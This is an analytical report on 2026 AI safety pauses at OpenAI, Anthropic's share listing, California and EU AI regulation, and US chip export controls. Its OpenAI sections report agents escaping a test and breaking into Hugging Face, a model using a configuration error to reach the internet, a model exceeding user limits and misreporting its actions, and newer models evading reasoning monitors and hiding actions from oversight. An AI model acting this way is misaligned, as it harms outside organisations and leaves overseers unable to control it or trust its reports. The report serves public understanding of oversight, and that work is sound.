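Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the essay, but news reports give different figures for different times of day. Tech Trenches reports a rise of about 7% in the morning, Reuters about 10% during the day, and Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* 11.4% shortly after 1 p.m. in New York. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, gives the closing price.

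| 30 November | Price | Rise since Friday's close |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | about $98 | about 7% |
| During the day (Reuters) | $101.10 | about 10% |
| 1:04 p.m. | $102.34 | 11.4% |
| Close | $106.45 | 15.9% |

The last three figures all imply a Friday close of about $91.88, so the reports are consistent and differ only because the shares kept rising.

The essay may have had little to do with the rise. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes*. Funds that copy those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of the essay, and many would have bought near the close. But index buying doesn't guarantee a rise. SpaceX shares fell by nearly 7% on the day the company joined the Nasdaq 100, according to The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot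 after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026). Anthropic also announced a notable result in cryptography on 30 November, which may have impressed some buyers.

The shares were already recovering before the essay appeared. They had closed at $97.17 on their first day, fallen below the $83 issue price in a broad sale of technology shares on 24 November, and touched $73.85 the next day. *Anthropic-Aktie im Fokus* (Zoller, 2026) reports that they were trading at $85.90 before the market opened on Friday 27 November, up 3.75%. Those figures and Friday's close imply a gain of about 11% that day. Because the shares rose that much on the last trading day before the announcement, their 16% rise on the day itself is weak evidence of what investors thought of it.

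The share sale is better evidence. By 19 November investors had had more than three weeks to read about the delay in the prospectus, and they still paid $83 a share, above the expected range of $70 to $78. They evidently didn't see a delay of a few weeks as a serious problem. But the company had released two new models ten days earlier and had told investors that its future depended on using AI to build better AI, so the price doesn't show how they would react to a pause with no end date.

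## OpenAI's pauses and releases in 2026

Before Anthropic announced its six-week delay in November 2026, OpenAI had halted parts of its own work several times. It had also released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical for cyberattacks, and cancelled the release of the next version. OpenAI called each halt a pause, although some covered individual experiments and one covered all training of its most capable models.

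### The July break-in and the two-week halt

In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and four services that Fortune (2026) did not name. The models were running without their usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected them to stay inside the test environment, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI later concluded from tests that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the break-in.

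OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon allowed a limited form of this work again, then decided case by case what else could resume. It announced the two-week halt in reinforcement learning on 18 August, after the halt had ended. Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued.

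OpenAI also admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run and test in which a model used tools. It extended the monitoring to all such work with its stronger models. Staff are now supposed to pause an activity if the software flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes.

### Astra reaches the Critical level

Late on 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model is at that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. The next day, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it was pausing any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements,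 such as isolated test environments and tighter limits on network access. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra experiments were still waiting, and OpenAI was moving safety research into the more secure environments first.

OpenAI also held back its largest planned RL run, for future versions of Astra. It restarted the run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

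On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra was at the Critical level. The model had scored 100% on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

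This classification did not itself stop anything. OpenAI had already restarted the largest run and judged its safeguards good enough, and it released Astra two days after the classification. It had called the halt in early August on suspicion alone, which was more cautious than waiting for proof. But OpenAI both wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them.

### The case for releasing Astra

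OpenAI had to consider that Astra might cause a serious attack either at a malicious user's direction or by acting without permission. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because Astra did not refuse every request, OpenAI also used separate software to detect misuse and limited who could use the model's full abilities.

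To test whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user, OpenAI set up honeypots, tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned task. It based them on the hardest tasks from the evaluation that had led to the July break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the targets in 56% of tests when OpenAI ran it without its production safeguards, while Astra never attacked them. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It also wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers could use them, which had been Anthropic's reason for sharing Mythos with selected organisations.

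OpenAI released Astra to a limited group of businesses on 3 September, 27 days after first saying that the model might be at the Critical level. The Next Web (2026) reported that Astra refused to write even demonstration attacks and that a company's administrator had to switch it on before employees could use it. OpenAI planned to give vetted security teams a less restricted version. Altman told Fox Business that the company's new standard of safety was "why it took us a while to get it out" (*OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*).

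The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Such attacks involve tampering with software that the victim will later install. The attacks took place in a simulation and harmed nobody.

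OpenAI's honeypot tests and AISI's simulation gave opposite results on whether Astra stays within its limits better than the older model. Both results could be right, because Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of mistake that caused the July incident without becoming more careful in unfamiliar situations. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, and Astra showed signs of doing so.

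OpenAI partly conceded the point. On 9 September, six days after the release, it revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to explain how the honeypot test related to Astra's training and to the July incident. It added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI therefore had good evidence that Astra was an improvement in the situations it had tested, but much weaker evidence about how it would behave elsewhere. A phased release with extra monitoring was a reasonable response to that uncertainty if the monitoring worked.

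### The September pause

On 20 September, a research model that OpenAI was training used a configuration error to get onto the internet and reach another company's chatbot. OpenAI had meant the model to work offline. It said the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, which it was preparing to release.

Mint reported that software alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the August rule, staff had 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If the rule covered this run, they took about five times as long as allowed.

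OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models and using them internally with tools. This pause was much broader than the August halts, which had let work continue wherever it met the new requirements. OpenAI disclosed the pause on 25 September and said it would last until the company had added further safeguards.

OpenAI's pause ended after 11 days. The company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. For those three weeks, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

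The main condition was that frontier models would train with no internet access. After the July break-in, OpenAI had kept a few connections for tasks such as logging and checking users' identities. During the September pause, it told teams of agents to try to break out, and they found flaws in almost every service that provided one of these connections. OpenAI repaired the flaws and improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That statement does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit, which a more capable agent might find.

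The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported that agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

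| Halt | What stopped | What continued | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Smaller runs, other research and customer products | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| From 7 August | Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra work that met them | Approval of each experiment once it met them |
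| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | Smaller-scale training and tests | New requirements for the training environment |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training, testing and tool-using internal work with the most capable models | Customer products and new releases | Repairs, better monitoring and a ban on internet access |

### Shelving one model and selling another

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become better at finishing difficult tasks but worse at staying within the limits that users set. It sometimes acted without asking permission or used outside tools when this could be unsafe, and it did not always report its actions accurately.

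Jain described a trade-off between avoiding these faults and making models more persistent, as OpenAI wanted. Earlier models often gave up too soon, which the company calls "model laziness". An agent that works around every obstacle is more useful, but it may treat a user's restriction as another obstacle. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause of the faults and keep improving the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

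Shelving the model served OpenAI's commercial interest as well as the public's. Few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, and after July another accident could have been very expensive. So the decision is weaker evidence that OpenAI would give up revenue for safety than if only outsiders had been at risk.

The day after shelving its new flagship, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model that it advertised as nearly as capable as Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Terra, a fast model for operating computers, followed on 26 October, and a new image generator on 4 November.

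OpenAI released the replacement flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November with a new version of Sol, 50 days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It had not planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra until October, so the gap in its product line lasted at most about seven weeks.

GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly fix the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, which rated the two new models about as well aligned as GPT-6 Astra on most tests. But they were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, which resembles one of those faults. Because the comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra may still have been considerably worse than the new models.

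The same report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and, in some tests, was better at evading software that monitors a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI had cited better monitoring as one reason it could resume training in October, so a model that evades monitoring weakens that case. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first released model that OpenAI rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tightened its monitoring in response, but thezvi doubted that this would be enough when it mattered most.

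### The commercial calendar

OpenAI made these decisions while it was raising money and competing closely with Anthropic. It considered Astra better than Anthropic's best models, but Willison (2026) noted that Astra scored five points below Claude Fable 5.1 on an index compiled by Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. Astra also trailed Meta's new model, Muse Spark 1.3. On the firm's index of coding agents, Astra matched the older Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. OpenAI was competitive, but it did not have a large enough lead to wait without losing much ground to its rivals.

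| Dates in 2026 | OpenAI's safety decisions | Commercial events |
|---|---|---|
| 14–18 August | Announces the two-week halt | Anthropic says its own safeguards make a pause unnecessary |
| 1–3 September | Rates Astra Critical and releases it to a limited group | Fable 5.1 and Muse Spark 1.3 have just come out |
| 20–25 September | Begins and discloses the broad pause | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, all on 22 September |
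| 28–29 September | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol and holds its annual conference for developers |
| 1–23 October | Resumes training, then announces it | OpenAI begins offering GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users |
| 9–19 November | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra with extra monitoring | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, then sells shares to the public |

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put its products' weekly users at 1.2 billion, about 50% more than ChatGPT had in late 2025. This growth gave the company some room to wait, but its investors were a more immediate concern. In November OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

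OpenAI wrote in August that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and after the September pause it also cited a competitive disadvantage. It gave no figure for lost sales. The harm to research is credible because its most capable models were idle for 11 days, but the company kept selling its products and launched three new models during the September pause.

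### What moved the decisions

Incidents are the strongest explanation for OpenAI's pauses. The broadest halts began soon after agents escaped in July and September, and OpenAI gave the escapes as the reason. In August it also told reporters that its new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the break-in, because it was tightening its standards as models grew more capable (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Both reasons are plausible, but OpenAI had known for months that its models were getting better at cyberattacks. It had treated a model as High for cyber risk since February, yet it did not properly isolate its research systems until after agents had escaped.

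The Preparedness Framework explains the stop of 7 August, which OpenAI ordered because Astra might have reached the Critical level. It does not explain the two-week halt or the September pause, which OpenAI ordered after escapes rather than after a capability rating. The company also said in August that it needed an approach beyond the current framework. GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved, not because of its capability level.

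Staff probably mattered too, although the evidence is mostly indirect. Dan Shipper, who runs the technology company Every, told Axios that researchers were worried because the problem was more widespread than they had first thought (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026). The previous head of safety systems and two other senior people who had worked on safety had recently left. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios he thought more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Neither Shipper nor Freedman works at OpenAI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, wrote on 6 September, three days after the release of Astra, that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He evidently thought OpenAI could responsibly release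 Astra but not continue at the same pace indefinitely.

Government attention seems to have had little to do with OpenAI's decision to pause. OpenAI did arrange for government agencies to test Astra, and the federal government had a voluntary review process. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because China would not. Although OpenAI chose to stop its own work, New York Assemblymember Alex Bores, a critic of the industry, pointed out that it had also lobbied to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

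Competition did not prevent the pauses. Anthropic maintained in August that it had no need for one, and OpenAI announced its halt anyway. Nine months earlier, Altman had declared a code red because of a competitor, so the same chief executive responded differently in the two cases. This partly supports the personal explanation, but the July break-in had also changed his incentives. Most of the harm from a badly contained agent would previously have fallen on outsiders, but after the break-in OpenAI had to expect that it would lose customers and staff if another agent escaped.

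Competition may have influenced how long the halts lasted and when OpenAI released its models. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) interpreted the September launch as an attempt to regain the initiative, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out two days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI's published reasons for its releases include neither regaining the initiative nor the timing of Anthropic's listing. OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to launch GPT-6.2 Astra as soon as it could, because it had cancelled the previous version and its best model was already two and a half months old.

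## California and the European Union: safety law against competitiveness

Lawmakers can bind every lab in their territory, but they worry that companies might withhold their products or move to a laxer state or country, taking jobs and tax revenue with them. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the European Union (EU) has about 450 million consumers but few frontier labs.

### What SB 1047 would have required

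In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. According to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. Probably no model on the market at the time was that large.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model against theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before using the model for anything except training and testing, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If the risk was unreasonable, the developer could not have released the model or even used it internally.

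Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued them if they broke the law. In judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have compared its precautions with those of developers of similarly powerful models. This would have helped a careful lab defend itself, but if all the labs had lowered their standards together, each could have cited the others' weaker precautions in its own defence.

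### Who fought over the bill

Opponents of the California bill relied heavily on arguments about competition. In its August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that only the federal government should regulate frontier models because AI mattered so much to American competitiveness and national security. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California and that the United States had to protect its advantage over rivals such as China, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. OpenAI also paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices, Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported.

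Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, saw "a real risk" that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release models in the state, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*. A vice president at Meta, which published open-weight models, wrote instead that the bill would endanger models that start-ups relied on (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

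Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. This answers the threat to move but not the threat to withhold models, although a company that withheld them would lose customers in a state of 39 million people. Wiener's office also pointed to two national security experts who supported the bill, so not everyone who worried about foreign rivals opposed it.

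AI companies were also divided over the bill. Wiener weakened it in August, partly at Anthropic's request, and Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk, who owned the lab xAI, supported the bill, as did Daniel Kokotajlo and another researcher who had left OpenAI over safety. The labs faced the same competitors and would have had the same duties, so competition alone can't explain why they took different sides.

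### The veto

The legislature passed the bill, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions", whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting.

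Newsom rejected the argument that only the federal government could act, writing that a California-only approach might well be warranted if it rested on evidence. He did not repeat the warning that companies would leave, but he mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Earlier that month, he had told a technology conference that he wanted the state to keep its dominance in AI. The California Chamber of Commerce thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put the state's position at "tremendous risk" (CalChamber (2024)).

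His objection to the size threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A governor concerned that smaller models may also be dangerous could ask for a broader law, or accept one that starts with the largest models. Exactly a year later, he signed a law with the same threshold.

### A narrower law

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend a policy. In June 2025 they recommended protecting employees who report dangers and requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed much of that advice. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

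| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10^26 operations; most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Release | Banned if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Allowed once the developer publishes a report on the model |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No such duty |
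| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty for a violation | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million |

SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to $50 million for a model trained with $500 million of computing power. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, which is too little to influence when a lab releases a model.

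SB 53 imposes a narrower reporting duty than SB 1047 would have. Under SB 1047, a model acting on its own without a user's request counted as a safety incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone, and a model's deception of its developer does not count during a test designed to provoke it. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents injured nobody and were in a test when they escaped, so OpenAI may have had no duty under SB 53 to report the incident to the state.

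In a letter to California, OpenAI (2025) again used the race argument, saying that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from them. It preferred national and European safety frameworks. Anthropic, however, endorsed SB 53. Newsom could now sign a bill that one leading lab supported and that did not block any model releases, so the changes in the bill explain his decision better than a change in his view of the danger.

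### Auditors without compulsory audits

By September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations. On 9 September Newsom signed two laws on auditing. From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI for compliance with state law to register with the state first. SB 813 lets the state approve independent organisations to check AI systems. Neither law requires a lab to hire an auditor, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains, although CBS News headlined its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A lab might still want an audit, because it could reduce the lab's legal liability if its model caused harm.

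According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because it feared another set of California-specific rules, while OpenAI supported them and called for "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements. OpenAI gave up little by supporting voluntary audits. Alex Bores, the New York legislator, had complained that it lobbied against mandatory ones.

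Nine days later Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked experts how to strengthen the state's safety laws, and the order raised the possibility of stationing auditors inside frontier labs and having the government verify an AI "kill switch". In 2024 he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. The break-ins are the most likely reason he changed his mind, though the labs' own calls for regulation also made the change politically safer. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide what to do with the experts' advice.

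### Did other states undercut California?

Several states copied California instead of trying to attract labs with weaker rules. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed Bores's RAISE Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewrite dropped the ban but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. Illinois later adopted its own law on audits.

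In Utah, Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a bill that would impose duties on developers above SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue. In February 2026 the White House told the state senate majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5% of the vote, so Republican voters evidently did not reject him for defying the White House. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

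Colorado weakened its AI law under pressure from a company and the federal government, not because another state had offered easier terms. It passed a broad AI act in 2024, and xAI and the Justice Department sued to stop it. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped many of the testing requirements.

### Attempts to override the states

Companies that dislike state laws can ask for preemption, a federal rule that overrides those laws. Supporters of preemption say 50 sets of rules would slow American companies in the race with China. President Trump made this argument in a December 2025 executive order, writing that the country was racing its adversaries for supremacy in AI and that companies needed freedom from cumbersome regulation to win.

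| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | Preemption in the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Trump's executive order | A Justice Department task force can sue states, and states with "onerous" AI laws lose some broadband money |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze in a draft House bill | House Democrats rejected it within hours |
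| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws | Not final by late November |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | One of its two authors is rewriting it |

Transformer reported the failure to include preemption of state AI laws in the defence bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of the later attempts. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that preemption would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that most of this is extra tax revenue the group assumed would come from faster use of AI.

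The race argument is weak against a law like SB 53, which mostly requires labs to publish documents and report accidents. Labs can do this without slowing their research by a month. The argument would be stronger against 50 different state bans on releasing models. One national standard is cheaper to follow, so companies could reasonably want one even if China had no AI industry.

Other opponents have different motives. State lawmakers want to keep their powers, and 203 of them from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that unions and consumer groups objected too. Yet the draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, more than California requires. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year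 preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group still thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Whether such a bargain is worthwhile depends on how well the federal government would enforce the audits and what the states would have done in those three years.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political committee that opposes separate state AI rules, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards.

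In November 2026 Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act with the Republican Jay Obernolte, now wants a federal minimum that leaves stricter state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. The Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate, and Trump could veto the bill.

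As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' AI safety laws, nor does the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. At a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Fiefia and Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

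### Europe's bargain of 2023

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems mainly by use, with strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants. ChatGPT didn't fit this scheme well because the model behind it could be used for thousands of purposes, so in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for the developers of such general-purpose models.

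France, Germany and Italy resisted binding duties in November, when negotiations on the act were nearly finished. They wanted companies to regulate themselves through codes of conduct, at first without penalties. Two start-ups, Mistral, founded in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, from Germany, had argued that binding duties would stop Europe from catching up with American labs. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022.

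The negotiators reached a compromise in December. Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, respect copyright law and summarise its training data. Developers of models that might cause large-scale harm, which the act calls "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. France and its allies won some relief for open-source models and a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show compliance, but they failed to keep the duties themselves voluntary.

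President Emmanuel Macron complained days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced. But in February 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested €15 million in it. Members of the European Parliament who had heard Mistral present itself as Europe's alternative to the large American companies felt misled. The deal made it harder to treat Mistral's commercial interest as Europe's strategic interest, though a small company may need a large partner to survive.

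### The Omnibus delay

Competitiveness arguments had more success after the act became law. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a 2024 report to the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying the act. That November the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

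The part on AI took effect in July 2026, days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It delayed the duties for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. Besides competitiveness, the Commission had a practical reason for the delay: standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. This could justify waiting for the standards even if Europe had no competitors.

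The delay mainly helped companies, many of them European, that build or use AI for particular jobs. It left the main duties on frontier labs in place. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

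### The first use of Europe's powers

The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A fine of 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be about $138 million, but exclusion from the European market is probably a bigger threat.

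The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. It asked developers of the most advanced models about security and outside testing. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. The act does not handicap only Western labs, since Chinese labs that sell in Europe have the same duties as American ones.

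In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that formal proceedings might begin that month or in January. The Commission had not yet fined either company.

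The companies may have a good defence, because the act exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, and the agents escaped during tests. But the act also requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce dangers that arise from development. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), lawyers disagree about how far the act reaches. If the exemption covers the break-ins, a lab could cause serious damage with an unreleased model and still not be covered by Europe's main law on AI.

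Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner who had presented the Omnibus, said that competition could push companies to sell products they had not tested enough. She added that if a company calls its own system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market (AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

### Threats and conduct

In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, as did Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign but kept selling in Europe, where the AI Act still applies to it. OpenAI and Anthropic kept their headquarters in San Francisco after California's SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to show that it complied.

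Companies have withheld products from Europe, usually for a limited time. Google opened Bard to Europeans about four months after first launching it elsewhere, and in 2024 Meta held back a model that could interpret images. Privacy law, not the AI Act, caused most of the difficulty in both cases. European lawmakers did not repeal their privacy rules to end the delays.

This record counts against the claim that jurisdictions must race to the bottom, but it comes from fairly mild laws. No lab has had to choose between accepting a ban like the one in SB 1047 and losing its customers in California, because Newsom vetoed the bill and Hochul had a similar ban removed. OpenAI's warnings about SB 1047 therefore went untested, and a company gains more from threatening to leave if lawmakers give way before it has to act on the threat.

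## Washington, Beijing and the sale of AI chips

Companies and officials who opposed state AI laws often warned that regulation would help China. The federal government can influence the AI race with China more directly, because it decides which chips American companies may sell there. A lab needs thousands of specialised chips to train a frontier model, and Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the best ones. Since 2022 American officials have banned sales of these chips to China, then allowed some sales, then tightened the rules again.

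### The first ban and the H20

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. Nvidia could no longer sell its best AI chips to China without a licence, which BIS would normally refuse. BIS was worried that China would use the chips for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Three weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in advanced chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible".

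Nvidia kept its Chinese customers by designing weaker chips that fell just below the limits, until BIS banned those too in October 2023. The Chinese lab DeepSeek used about 2,000 of them to train the model behind its sudden success in January 2025. Nvidia had been able to sell those chips to China legally for about a year, though many commentators took DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the chip ban, not money.

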